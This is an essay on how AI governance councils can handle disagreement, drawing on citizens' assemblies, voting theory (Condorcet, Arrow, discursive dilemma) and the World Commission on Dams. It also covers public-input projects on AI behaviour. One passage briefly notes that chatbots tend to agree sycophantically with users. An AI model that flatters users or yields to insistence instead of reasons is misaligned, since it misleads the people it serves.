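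This was a compromise in the first section's sense, and meta-agreement made it possible. But the Christians still opposed legal protection for gay people, and both sides had wanted fewer deaths from the start. Brooks and Roberts might likewise admit that the other is defending something real. A council member who refuses any trade-off could admit this too and still have no concession to offer.

Discussion can also move members toward an extreme. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a 12-member citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road, the option at one extreme.

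A newer measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, tests whether people's preferences are consistent with their reasons. Participants rate a list of arguments and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so if a group's average gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, its index rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Two people who disagree about everything can still have a small gap if they disagree about the policies roughly as much as about the arguments. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that researchers have validated the index on 19 deliberations of the kind citizens' assemblies hold, and that it reliably rises over successful ones. That supports the idea of meta-agreement, although the evidence may be somewhat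 circular, depending on how "successful" is defined.

Trying to get every member to fit the same ordering has a drawback. A member who ranks neutral information last has a coherent view, even though it doesn't fit the ordering. If the others persuade her to see the matter their way, *S* goes up, but the council may lose the only person who noticed a problem with the middle option.

### When discussion makes people more extreme

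In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) asked 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. A working paper of the same title (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reported that discussion also increased agreement within the groups, while the division between the two cities grew significantly.

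Psychologists call this group polarization and usually offer two explanations. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments a person hears support the side she already favours, so she gains more reasons for it. People also want the group's approval, so they shift towards whatever position seems likely to earn it.

This result is a reason to be cautious about unanimity. Suppose a company fills its council with people who mostly favour free discussion of assisted dying. After a year of meetings, they may agree more than ever, and the company might conclude that the question is settled, even though the council could have moved further from Brooks than when it started. This risk is one of the better arguments for diverse membership, because a member who disagrees brings in the missing arguments and makes it less obvious which opinion will please the other members.

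However, this argument compares separate studies. The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, so we can't tell from that experiment what mixed groups would have done in the same conditions. Deliberative polls mix people, but they also supply balanced briefings and trained moderators, either of which could account for the difference. A company that seated both sides without providing briefings or moderators should not assume it would get the same results as a deliberative poll.

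### Ireland and France

Irish voters put a ban on most abortions into their constitution in 1983. The Eighth Amendment recognised the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother" (quoted in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). In 2016 parliament asked a citizens' assembly what to do about the amendment.

The assembly's chair, Judge Mary Laffoy, later described the process to a committee of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). A polling company recruited 99 members to match the adult population on age, gender, social class and region. Over five weekends, the members heard from 25 experts, six women affected by the amendment and 17 advocacy groups from both sides. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. Laffoy chose nearly all the expert speakers for their impartiality. The exception was ethics,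 where members heard an overview of ethical reasoning and then one case for each side. Members also helped revise the wording of the ballot papers.

Members then voted in secret, and the Citizens' Assembly's *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) gives the results. They recommended by 79 votes to 12 that the provision should not stay as it was. They were much more divided about what should happen to it, voting 50 to 39 to replace or amend it and 51 to 38 to give parliament explicit power to legislate. On the central moral question, 64 per cent thought that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, which left a minority of more than a third.

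Members came closest to unanimity on abortion where there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, which 99 per cent supported. But Irish law already allowed abortion in those cases, so this vote is poor evidence that discussion had brought people together. The ballots also recorded only members' final views, so showing that the five weekends changed minds would require a survey from before the first one.

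The votes do show how a shared ordering of the options can help a divided group. About 36 per cent of those who voted opposed abortion without restriction as to reasons, 31 per cent supported it up to 12 weeks, 28 per cent up to 22 weeks and 5 per cent with no time limit. If these members are lined up from most to least restrictive, the middle member is in the 12-week group, although fewer than a third chose that limit.

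Lawmakers reached broadly the same conclusion as the assembly but did not adopt all its recommendations. A parliamentary committee voted 14 to 6 for repeal without replacement, with the chair abstaining (Murphy, 2017, *Eighth Amendment Committee Vote in Favour of Repeal*). It backed abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks by 12 votes to 5 (Hot Press, 2017). It rejected abortion on the ground of a serious but non-fatal foetal abnormality (Oireachtas, 2017, *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter*), although 80 per cent of the assembly had supported it. The committee also considered a separate socio-economic ground unnecessary, and three dissenting members wrote their own report, according to The University Times.

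In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed to remove the Eighth Amendment and let parliament regulate abortion by law. An act later that year allowed abortion up to 12 weeks without restriction as to reasons. The assembly's 64 per cent vote was on a different question, so the closer comparison with the referendum is the 87 per cent of members who voted against keeping the provision as it was. This suggests that support for change was much higher in the assembly than among the public. Discussion may have changed members' minds, or the draw may have selected more people from one side, since the quotas did not cover opinions on abortion.

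The assembly did not reconcile opponents outside it. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reported that the Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" and accused it of abandoning even the pretence of balance. Dissenting members may have felt differently after sitting through the process, but we can't tell from a secret ballot whether the 12 who wanted to keep the amendment thought they had been given a fair hearing.

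France offers slightly better evidence about the losing side, on a subject much closer to the council's. Its Citizens' Convention on the End of Life brought together 184 people, chosen by lottery, for nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. About 76 per cent voted to open access to some form of assisted dying. The convention's final report set out the minority's reasons as well as the majority's, and 162 of 176 members voted to approve it.

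Around 40 members had declined to support assisted dying, but only 14 declined to support the report. If roughly the same people took part in both votes, at least two dozen members approved a document whose main recommendation they had not supported. Some of them probably liked other parts of it, such as the proposals for better palliative care. Still, this is close to the acceptance a council could hope for from Brooks, who would lose, say so in print, and sign the record as a fair account of what happened.

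The French parliament was slower and more divided. The government introduced a bill in 2024, but it lapsed when President Macron dissolved the National Assembly. The new Assembly first passed a bill to legalise assisted dying in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199. Opponents cast about 40 per cent of those votes, a much larger share than in the convention. The disagreement persisted after a well-run deliberation and two years of public argument.

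### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have borrowed parts of these methods, though usually without the long conversations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used an online platform called Polis to propose short statements and vote on one another's. They could not reply to each other, so they were hardly deliberating. The software found two groups with different voting patterns. The groups disagreed, for example, on a statement that the AI should prioritise personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare.

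The researchers left that statement out. They built the public's list of principles from statements with broad support in both groups, trained an experimental model on it, and published the results in 2024. This was an early demonstration that a company could turn public input into training material, but it mostly avoided the disagreement between the groups. A chatbot will still get requests in which a user's liberty conflicts with other people's welfare, and if the list has no principle for such cases, something else in its training will determine the answer.

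In 2025, OpenAI gathered public views without having participants meet. It asked more than 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. Where the two differed, the company changed some rules, put off other changes and rejected the rest. For instance, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. The process left a public record of some disagreements and how the company responded, but OpenAI's staff decided which objections to accept.

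In the newest experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents took part in the deliberation. The study recruited 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes, in random order, for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance. In one process, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the policy.

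On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Agents therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct participation. Anthis and colleagues report a figure of 68 per cent, which comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. People also revised their budgets after each process, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them, so they learned only slightly less by sending an agent.

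Another AI agent wrote the final budget, and the split depended partly on factors unrelated to the merits. In 5,947 further discussions among agents representing simulated people, an agent had more influence if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. One human participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". A budget is also unusually easy to compromise on, because money can be divided in any proportion. The discussions were part of an experiment, and their results were not binding.

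The researchers chose a budget because their first design produced too little conflict. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents had drafted policies in ordinary prose, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. One reason may be that AI agents start with less varied views than people do. In Flechtner's 1,980 runs on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, groups of five agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. The agents were as respectful and ready to give reasons as human participants, but their Deliberative Reason Index rose only slightly, mainly on tractable questions and not on ethically contested ones. Telling the agents to adopt different personas did not reproduce the human pattern. For now, an agent seems more useful for helping Brooks state his case than for replacing the argument between Brooks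 and Roberts.

### Showing the split and still deciding

Some theorists think agreement is the wrong goal. Iris Marion Young argued that appeals to the common good can favour powerful people's interests, because they require others to set aside their particular concerns. Chantal Mouffe considered the pursuit of a universal rational consensus a threat to democracy, since it denies conflicts that will not disappear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) makes a related case about chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. It argues that AI systems should point out conflicts between values, and should change position in response to new reasons rather than a user's insistence.

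The same distinction is useful for a council, because someone reading the minutes can't tell whether a member was persuaded or worn down unless they include her reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that AI developers collect people's justifications along with their judgements, and document where those people disagree.

The opposing view is that a council exists to reach decisions, and that more discussion leaves the current policy in place for longer. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that disagreement takes time and makes communication harder. Publishing dissent can also weaken a decision, because a company that dislikes a recommendation can use the dissent as an excuse to ignore it.

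These aims conflict less than they seem to. The Irish assembly published its vote counts, and its chair promised that the report would include "dissenting voices", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*. The assembly still delivered its recommendations. The French convention printed the minority's reasons, which may have helped members of the minority approve the report. Recording dissent takes a few pages and doesn't require members to keep deliberating.

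The real conflict comes earlier, when members choose the wording. Brooks and Roberts could both sign a statement that the chatbot should treat people who ask about assisted dying with compassion and respect. They would appear to agree, but an engineer would then have to decide whether compassion includes telling a user which countries allow it. If the council instead drafts the rule "tell adults where assisted dying is legal if they ask", Brooks may well refuse to sign, but the members will know what they need to decide.

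## Can a voting rule settle what deliberation leaves open?

If Brooks refuses to sign a rule that tells adults where assisted dying is legal, the other members can outvote him. The council will then have a decision, but a slightly different council, or the same council with a different chair, might have made a different one. These effects are easiest to see with numbers, so suppose a company asks its board whether to release a new AI model. All the figures about this board are invented.

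### Changing the members moves the median

Nine board members agree about the model's benefits. Each states the highest chance of a serious accident they would accept in return, and the answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8 and 10 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 3. If the members vote on where to set the limit, 3 per cent beats every other number, because five members want a limit of 3 or lower and five want 3 or higher. Engineers put the model's risk at 4 per cent, so the board votes five to four against releasing it.

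The company then replaces the two strictest members with people who would accept 6 and 9 per cent. The median rises to 5, and the new board approves the same model by six votes to three. None of the seven members who stayed has changed their mind. The new membership reversed the decision but barely reduced the disagreement, as the average gap between any two members fell only from 3.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

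Replacing a member changes the limit only if it changes the median. If the company had replaced the member at 10 per cent with someone at 60, the median would still have been 3. This makes the median hard to manipulate, since the member at 10 can't raise the limit by claiming to accept 60. If the board used the average instead, the same lie would raise the limit from 4.1 to 9.7 per cent. But the median also gives someone with a very unusual view no more influence than someone just to one side of the middle, which may disappoint a constituency that fought for a seat.

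Supporters of representation can reply that the new median may be better if the new members bring the board closer to the public. That is a good reason to care who sits on the board, but it concerns whose views should prevail. The members at 2 and 10 per cent will still disagree after the vote.

### Three options and no winner

Suppose the company can release the model to everyone, release it only to approved customers, or withhold it. Three members rank these options as follows.

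| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Release | Restricted release | Withhold |
| B | Restricted release | Withhold | Release |
| C | Withhold | Release | Restricted release |

C might rank restricted release last because it gives a few rich customers an advantage, and C thinks a powerful model should be available to everybody or nobody. A and C prefer release to restricted release, A and B prefer restricted release to withholding, and B and C prefer withholding to release. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is a voting cycle, also called Condorcet's paradox after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

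If the chair takes the options two at a time, the order of the votes determines the result, because the option saved for the final vote always wins. When members first choose between release and restricted release, release wins and then loses to withholding. When they first choose between restricted release and withholding, restricted release wins and then loses to release.

Other ways of counting have different faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is unavoidable for any rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, if it has to meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out:

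- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

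With more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Voting on pairs fails the social ordering condition, as the three members found. The Borda count, which gives options points for their place in each ranking, avoids cycles but fails independence. In the encyclopedia's example, three people rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. When the voter who ranks A first moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 points to 9, although everyone still ranks A and B in the same order. Borda is said to have replied to such complaints that his scheme was meant for honest people.

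*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as formally a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. Arrow required a rule that could handle any set of rankings, but a real board only needs one that can handle the rankings its members hold. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, therefore went too far when they concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

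Cycles can't arise when all the rankings fit one ordering of the options along a line, as in meta-agreement. Such preferences are called single-peaked, because each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the line runs from withholding through restricted release to release, A and B fit it, but C ranks restricted release last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no other order works for these rankings either. Each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so somebody will always rank the middle one last.

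If C decides that restricted release is a tolerable second best, that option beats each of the others by two votes to one, even though A, B and C still have three different favourites. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences fit this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a full ranking, with the median voter's favourite (here B's) at the top. Discussion can make this pattern more common, as List and colleagues found in their deliberative polls, but can't guarantee it.

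A board with an even number of members may still tie. One solution is to add a "phantom" voter, a fixed ranking that counts as one more vote. But somebody has to choose that ranking, and one that put withholding first would break every tie between withholding and another option in favour of caution.

### When both reasons pass but the decision fails

Suppose the company's rules allow a release only if two statements are true: "the evidence is adequate" and "the benefits justify the remaining risk". The first is mostly about facts and the second mostly about values. The three members vote on both.

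| Member | Is the evidence adequate? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each member is consistent, but the board as a whole has accepted both conditions for release and rejected the release. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. If the board votes on the decision itself, it withholds the model without a majority for any reason to do so. Voting on the two conditions instead would release a model that two of the three members think the board should withhold.

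More conditions can make this worse. Suppose the board also requires that the company could withdraw the model if something went wrong, and each member rejects a different one of the three conditions. All three conditions pass by two votes to one, so a board that votes on reasons will release the model against the wishes of every member. List and Pettit give a similar example, in which employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

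They also proved a general result about methods for combining yes-or-no judgements. If a method must accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike and treat all statements alike, it cannot guarantee that the group will have a view on every statement, never contradict itself and accept everything that follows from its views.

List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the dilemma disappears if members can be placed in a row so that, on every statement, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If C also thought that the benefits were too small, the members could stand in the order A, B, C. The majority would then find the evidence adequate and the benefits insufficient, and would withhold the model, which is B's position.

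Another solution is to settle the reasons first and let them determine the decision. This suits a body that has to publish reasons, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes the list of conditions. Members may also disagree about which statements are the reasons. A member who is certain that the company must not release the model may infer that the benefits can't be large enough, while a colleague assesses the benefits first and uses that assessment to decide about release.

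A high enough threshold also prevents contradictions. A consistent member can accept at most two of the statements "the evidence is adequate", "the benefits justify the risk" and "the company should not release the model", so the three cannot all have the support of more than two thirds of the board. But this board has only three members, so more than two thirds means all of them, and none of the statements would pass.

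A company can also face the dilemma when its votes are spread over months. Its board might approve a testing standard in January and a policy on acceptable risk in June, then find in September that a model satisfies both but most members oppose its release. The same could happen if one panel judged the evidence and another judged the benefits.

### How often do real groups get stuck?

In large elections, cycles are rare. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head-to-head. They found one in 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States, in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and in all 328 Australian elections they examined. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, reconstructed voters' rankings from surveys after 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of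 a cycle in any of them. The one apparent case, Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented voters. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that voters' rankings are far from random because one or a few lines of political conflict shape how people see the parties.

The evidence is less reassuring for boards, because they are small and their questions are often new. Only 74 per cent of the 22,309 online polls in Todd and Volić's data had a Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the others probably ended in ties, which small groups easily produce. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) cites a finding that real cycles were much more common in smaller sets of voters. Even so, three people who ranked three options at random would produce a cycle only one time in 18, so a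 board that keeps its list of options short should not expect many cycles.

When there is a cycle, the winner can depend on the counting method. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah, who won the actual election, also wins under three standard methods for breaking cycles. Arab wins under Todd and Volić's method, which favors candidates who win by large margins and lose by small ones. A board should therefore choose its method before it knows the rankings, because after that an argument about counting would just be another argument about the model.

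The three examples also leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so a member who slightly dislikes restricted release counts the same as one who is appalled by it. Arrow later acknowledged that asking voters to grade each option, for example as "good" or "bad", allows possibilities that his theorem doesn't cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when those conditions are restated for grades. But members have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ greatly, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

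Quadratic voting measures how strongly members feel by having them spend tokens on votes. The number of tokens required is the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes one token and two votes take four, as *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains. Suppose two members mildly favour release and spend one token each, while a third spends nine tokens on three votes against. Release fails by three votes to two, and the third member has fewer tokens left for other decisions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) contrasts this with score voting, where members give up nothing to submit an extreme score and so have little reason not to exaggerate.

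*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) contains results implying that quadratic voting becomes efficient as the number of voters grows, but this gives little assurance for a board of nine. There is also a moral objection to giving stronger feelings more weight, because a member who is calm about a risk to strangers may have as good a case as one who is furious about it. A member who thinks that no benefit could justify the risk can also spend every token and still lose.

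Members can also trade votes across issues without any tokens. Suppose a body has three members, A, B and C. A wants a wider release and B wants stricter privacy rules. Each proposal is worth 5 points to the member who wants it and leaves each of the other two 2 points worse off, so both fail by two votes to one. If A and B agree to support each other's proposals, both pass. A and B each gain 3 points overall and C loses 4, so the group gains 2. But if C had lost 4 points on each proposal, the same trade would have left the group 2 points worse off, and A and B would have had just as much reason to make it.

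Trading votes is harder on matters of conviction. A member who gave up a vote on assisted dying in return for a vote on privacy would have trouble explaining this to the people she speaks for, especially if she joined as their delegate. Members of a council that meets once about one policy have no other votes to trade.

### Whom each rule favours

When members want opposite things on the same question, the board needs a way to act despite the disagreement. A voting rule has to set both the number of votes a proposal needs and what happens when it falls short. Suppose the original nine members, whose limits ran from 1 to 10 per cent, can't reach the required number. If the board has to approve a release, the release is blocked, but if the board has to vote to stop it, the release goes ahead.

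| Votes needed | Highest risk that goes ahead if the board must approve | Highest risk that goes ahead if the board must object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 6 of 9 (two thirds) | 2% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 1% | 10% |

Under majority rule, the result is the same whether the company asks the board to approve a release or to object to it. Under a two-thirds rule, the choice of question can change the outcome. Four members would accept the model with a 4 per cent risk and five would not, so neither side has the required six votes. The company therefore withholds the model if release needs the board's approval, and releases it if the board must object to stop it. A supermajority rule favours the default, so although it is often described as cautious, it is cautious only when the default is to withhold.

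Majority rule favours the median member and whoever chose that member. It has no bias towards the status quo when the number of voters is odd and none abstains, but it can leave a stable minority with nothing. Four members who lose every vote by five to four hold 44 per cent of the seats but don't change any outcome. Barbaro and Kurella mention that some theorists see voting cycles as protection against a tyranny of the majority. If any winning coalition can be beaten by another, today's losers have a better chance of winning later.

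A veto for each group protects minorities more directly. A body can require a majority within every group, much as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, does with its chambers. This protects small groups as well as large ones, but only if they have a veto and prefer the current policy to the proposal. If the chatbot already discusses assisted dying freely, a veto doesn't help Brooks, because he wants the policy changed. A company with its own veto could keep the current policy indefinitely without persuading anyone.

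Vetoes also appear in the theory. The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions but required only a group's strict preferences, not its ties, to be consistent. The only rules that remain are what he called "liberum veto" oligarchies, in which some set of members gets its way whenever they all agree, and any one of them can block a preference that goes against their own. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, the rule is fair in one sense, but List and Pettit warn that usually a group that needs wide agreement "would be unable to get anything done".

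A deadlock on an AI council can also mean that the model's training settles the question, using a way of combining opinions that the council's members never chose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) explains that common training methods compress many people's preferences into a single score, and surveys conditions under which such methods provably violate desirable properties of aggregation.

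Sometimes members can avoid the conflict by agreeing on less. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept an outcome and a modest reason for it without agreeing on the deeper principle. People may want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because ecosystems need them, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Similarly, one member might support a six-month trial of a model in hospitals because patients would benefit, and another because a trial is the best way to find faults before a wider release.

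Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on a general principle that leaves particular cases open, such as a law that requires regulation to be "reasonable". The statement about compassion and respect that Brooks and Roberts could both sign is an agreement of this second kind. It gives more discretion to the employee who has to apply it than an agreement on a specific outcome would.

This approach mainly benefits the losers, because the council has not declared their moral views false and they can rely on those views in the next case. In Sunstein's words, "They lose a decision, but not the world." He thinks the approach particularly suits judges, who are short of time and lack the democratic standing to impose a grand theory, whereas elected politicians may properly argue from first principles. In both respects, a company's council is more like a court than a parliament. *Bridging the Gap*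 (2021) argues for a similar agreement on AI policy between people who emphasise near-term concerns and those who emphasise long-term ones.

But modest agreements tend to favour existing practice. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission disagreed about how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and lacked the evidence to set sentences by how well they deterred crime. They based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. That let them finish the job, but Sunstein concedes that they may have built past ignorance or prejudice into the guidelines. An AI board that based its limit on the average risk of previous releases would similarly favour the people who had approved those releases.

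Publishing dissents doesn't change the result of a vote, but it helps a minority that expects to return to the question and outsiders who want to know how close the decision was. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a workshop in Montreal where residents compared images of public spaces from two AI models. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the model tuned to local preferences, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A company could truthfully report that 70 per cent of the judgements that expressed a preference favoured the tuned model, although these were only a third of all judgements. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that simplifying people's judgements is acceptable if, among other conditions, the record keeps known dissent and the people affected can appeal or seek a revision. The right to appeal matters because a published objection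 can't change a decision by itself.

An expiry date on a decision gives dissenters another chance without requiring them to win the argument first. The side it favours depends on what expires. After a year, supporters of a restricted release might need a new majority to extend the permission, or opponents of release might need one to renew a ban. Repeated votes also favour whoever can afford to keep preparing for them, usually the company. An expiry date does very little if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, because people will still have copies when the permission ends.

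Finally, the board can leave the choice to users or countries. For example, adult users could decide whether to turn on a chatbot's discussion of assisted dying. This gives Roberts nearly everything he wants and Brooks very little, because Brooks is worried about what the chatbot says to other people. This option looks neutral mainly to people who already think the individual should decide.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that such personal choices can even conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose that only one person can receive a chatbot's guide to assisted dying. An opponent of assisted dying would prefer that nobody read the guide, but would rather read it himself than let it influence a supporter. The supporter would most like the opponent to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself whether to read it, the opponent declines and the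 supporter accepts. Yet both would have preferred that the opponent read it. The conflict arises because each cares about what the other reads, as people with moral objections often do.

Leaving the choice to countries favours the majority in each one. The chatbot could follow one policy in Colombia and another in Kenya, and more people would probably live under a rule they accept than if one council chose for both. Minorities within each country would still lose, and some people could get around their country's policy by travelling or using a foreign account. This solution works much less well for a downloadable model, because if one country allows its release, people in the others can get it too, so in practice the most permissive country decides for everyone.

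## What happened when other fields seated the opposing sides on one body?

Many dam-building governments also wanted to keep the choice for themselves when an international commission tried to set standards for large dams in the late 1990s. Its members included the head of a company that supplied dam equipment and an activist who had gone on hunger strike against a dam. Forestry and farming have had similar mixed bodies, and in the 1980s a British committee had to decide what scientists may do with human embryos. All four bodies made their main decisions long enough ago that we can see whether people outside the meetings accepted them.

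### Dams: agreement inside, rejection outside

Large dams provide many people with electricity and irrigation but severely harm those whose homes they flood. Evidence can show how much power a dam produces and how many people it displaces, but not how much displacement the power is worth. By the 1990s, protests had made this conflict a problem for lenders too. *Overreach and Response* (Briscoe, 2010) reports that World Bank lending for hydropower fell by 90 per cent in that decade. John Briscoe, a Bank official, helped design the World Commission on Dams and later opposed its recommendations, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

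In 1997 the Bank and the World Conservation Union, an environmental organisation, brought supporters and critics of dams together in Gland, Switzerland, where they agreed to set up the commission. Choosing its members nearly ended the project. *A Watershed in Global Governance*, an independent assessment (Dubash, Dupar and colleagues, 2001), describes months of hostile exchanges. Staff of the two organisations thought the meeting had authorised them to pick the members, but the campaigners expected to share the decision. Campaigners called the first list of ten names "an insult" because it had no active opponents of dams and no direct representatives of displaced communities. They threatened to leave, and the organisers threatened to go on without them.

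Both sides had at least accepted Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, as chair. Campaigners respected his record in the struggle against apartheid. Companies noted that he had approved a large dam, as he pointed out in his preface to the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development*. Asmal threatened to resign if the groups could not agree on the other members. The organisers then let a few representatives of the competing interests join the selection, and in January 1998 they settled on 12 people. The main addition was Medha Patkar, who led the movement against dams on India's Narmada river. She sat with Göran Lindahl, chief executive of the engineering company ABB, and Jan Veltrop, a former president of ICOLD, the dam engineers' international association. Veltrop joined in September 1998 to replace another former president, Wolfgang Pircher, who withdrew after the first meeting.

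Asmal took his decision rule, "sufficient consensus", from the African National Congress. Members looked for rough agreement where they could and left difficult issues for later, and no single member could veto the whole report. They spent most of two years gathering evidence together before they argued about criteria. Hearing from displaced people in person seems to have affected them more than technical studies on the same subject. Veltrop's colleagues all praised his willingness to listen to people he disagreed with.

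This worked surprisingly well. The commission published a consensus report in 2000, which found that dams had made a considerable contribution to development but in too many cases at "an unacceptable and often unnecessary price". It recommended that builders negotiate with everyone whose rights were involved or who bore the risks. Patkar added a comment that the report neglected deeper problems with development, but she signed. Shen Guoyi of China's water ministry had resigned midway through, apparently because her government was uneasy about the range of views on the commission. (Dubash and colleagues date her resignation to early 2000 and Briscoe to 1998.)

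The commission's authority ended with its report. According to Briscoe, no dam-building country accepted its 26 guidelines, and the World Bank rejected them too. ICOLD's president, C. V. J. Varma, wrote that the association could not agree with conclusions based on such a limited database, although Veltrop had signed them. Opponents of dams were happier. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000) reproduced a statement by Patrick McCully of the International Rivers Network, who said that the report vindicated much of what critics had long argued. When the Bank gave its response, 85 organisations backed a Swiss group's letter of protest, the Mail & Guardian reported. Campaigners also accused Bank officials of lobbying borrowing countries against the guidelines, which the Bank denied.

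The World Commission on Dams' recommendations did win some support. The River Resource Hub's *Governments and funders that endorse the WCD recommendations* lists the Swedish and German aid agencies among those that adopted them, and the bank HSBC among lenders that drew on them. The World Bank endorsed the commission's broad priorities but criticised specific guidelines.

### Why the agreement did not spread

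Dubash and colleagues call part of the problem "constituency drift". Members had to compromise with one another without losing the trust of the people who had put them forward. They changed their minds over two years of site visits and shared reading that their constituencies had not taken part in. The commission held regional hearings, and 600 people affected by Brazilian dams came to the one in São Paulo. But it designed the hearings for people to testify to the members, so the two sides in the audience had little chance to talk to each other. This format was deliberate and kept the meetings politically balanced. The organisers expected wider consensus to take longer.

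Members from campaigning organisations worked hard to prevent the drift by consulting their networks before each meeting, but industry organised itself late. ABB gave up most of its hydropower business while the commission was at work, and other companies began to feel that Lindahl was no longer their best spokesman. He offered to resign in favour of someone from another company, but Asmal and the other members refused because they did not want to disturb the relationships they had built. Industry therefore kept its seat but lost much of its representation, and at the last meeting Lindahl's head of environment signed off on the report in his place.

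People on both sides complained about drift. One campaigner thought that some members were less opposed to dams than expected, and a World Bank official was disappointed that a member from government had accepted such far-reaching limits on governments. Requiring members to get their constituencies' approval might have kept them closer to their constituencies' views, but it would have made agreement less likely.

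A different division of seats might not have helped either. India's water officials complained that they had too little say and regarded both Indian members as opponents of dams. But if governments had held more seats, the campaigners would probably have left. One activist said that the movement took part only because governments, whose policies it opposed, had a weak role.

Briscoe's more basic objection is that governments answer to all their citizens while campaigners answer only to other campaigners, so the commission should not have tried to limit what governments could build. In the terms used earlier, the activists lacked authorization from most of the people who would have gained from new dams. The objection is serious, especially for people without electricity, who had no movement of their own to nominate a member. But it depends on displaced villagers having some influence over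 the government that is flooding their village. Where they have little, a seat for someone like Patkar may be the closest they get to representation.

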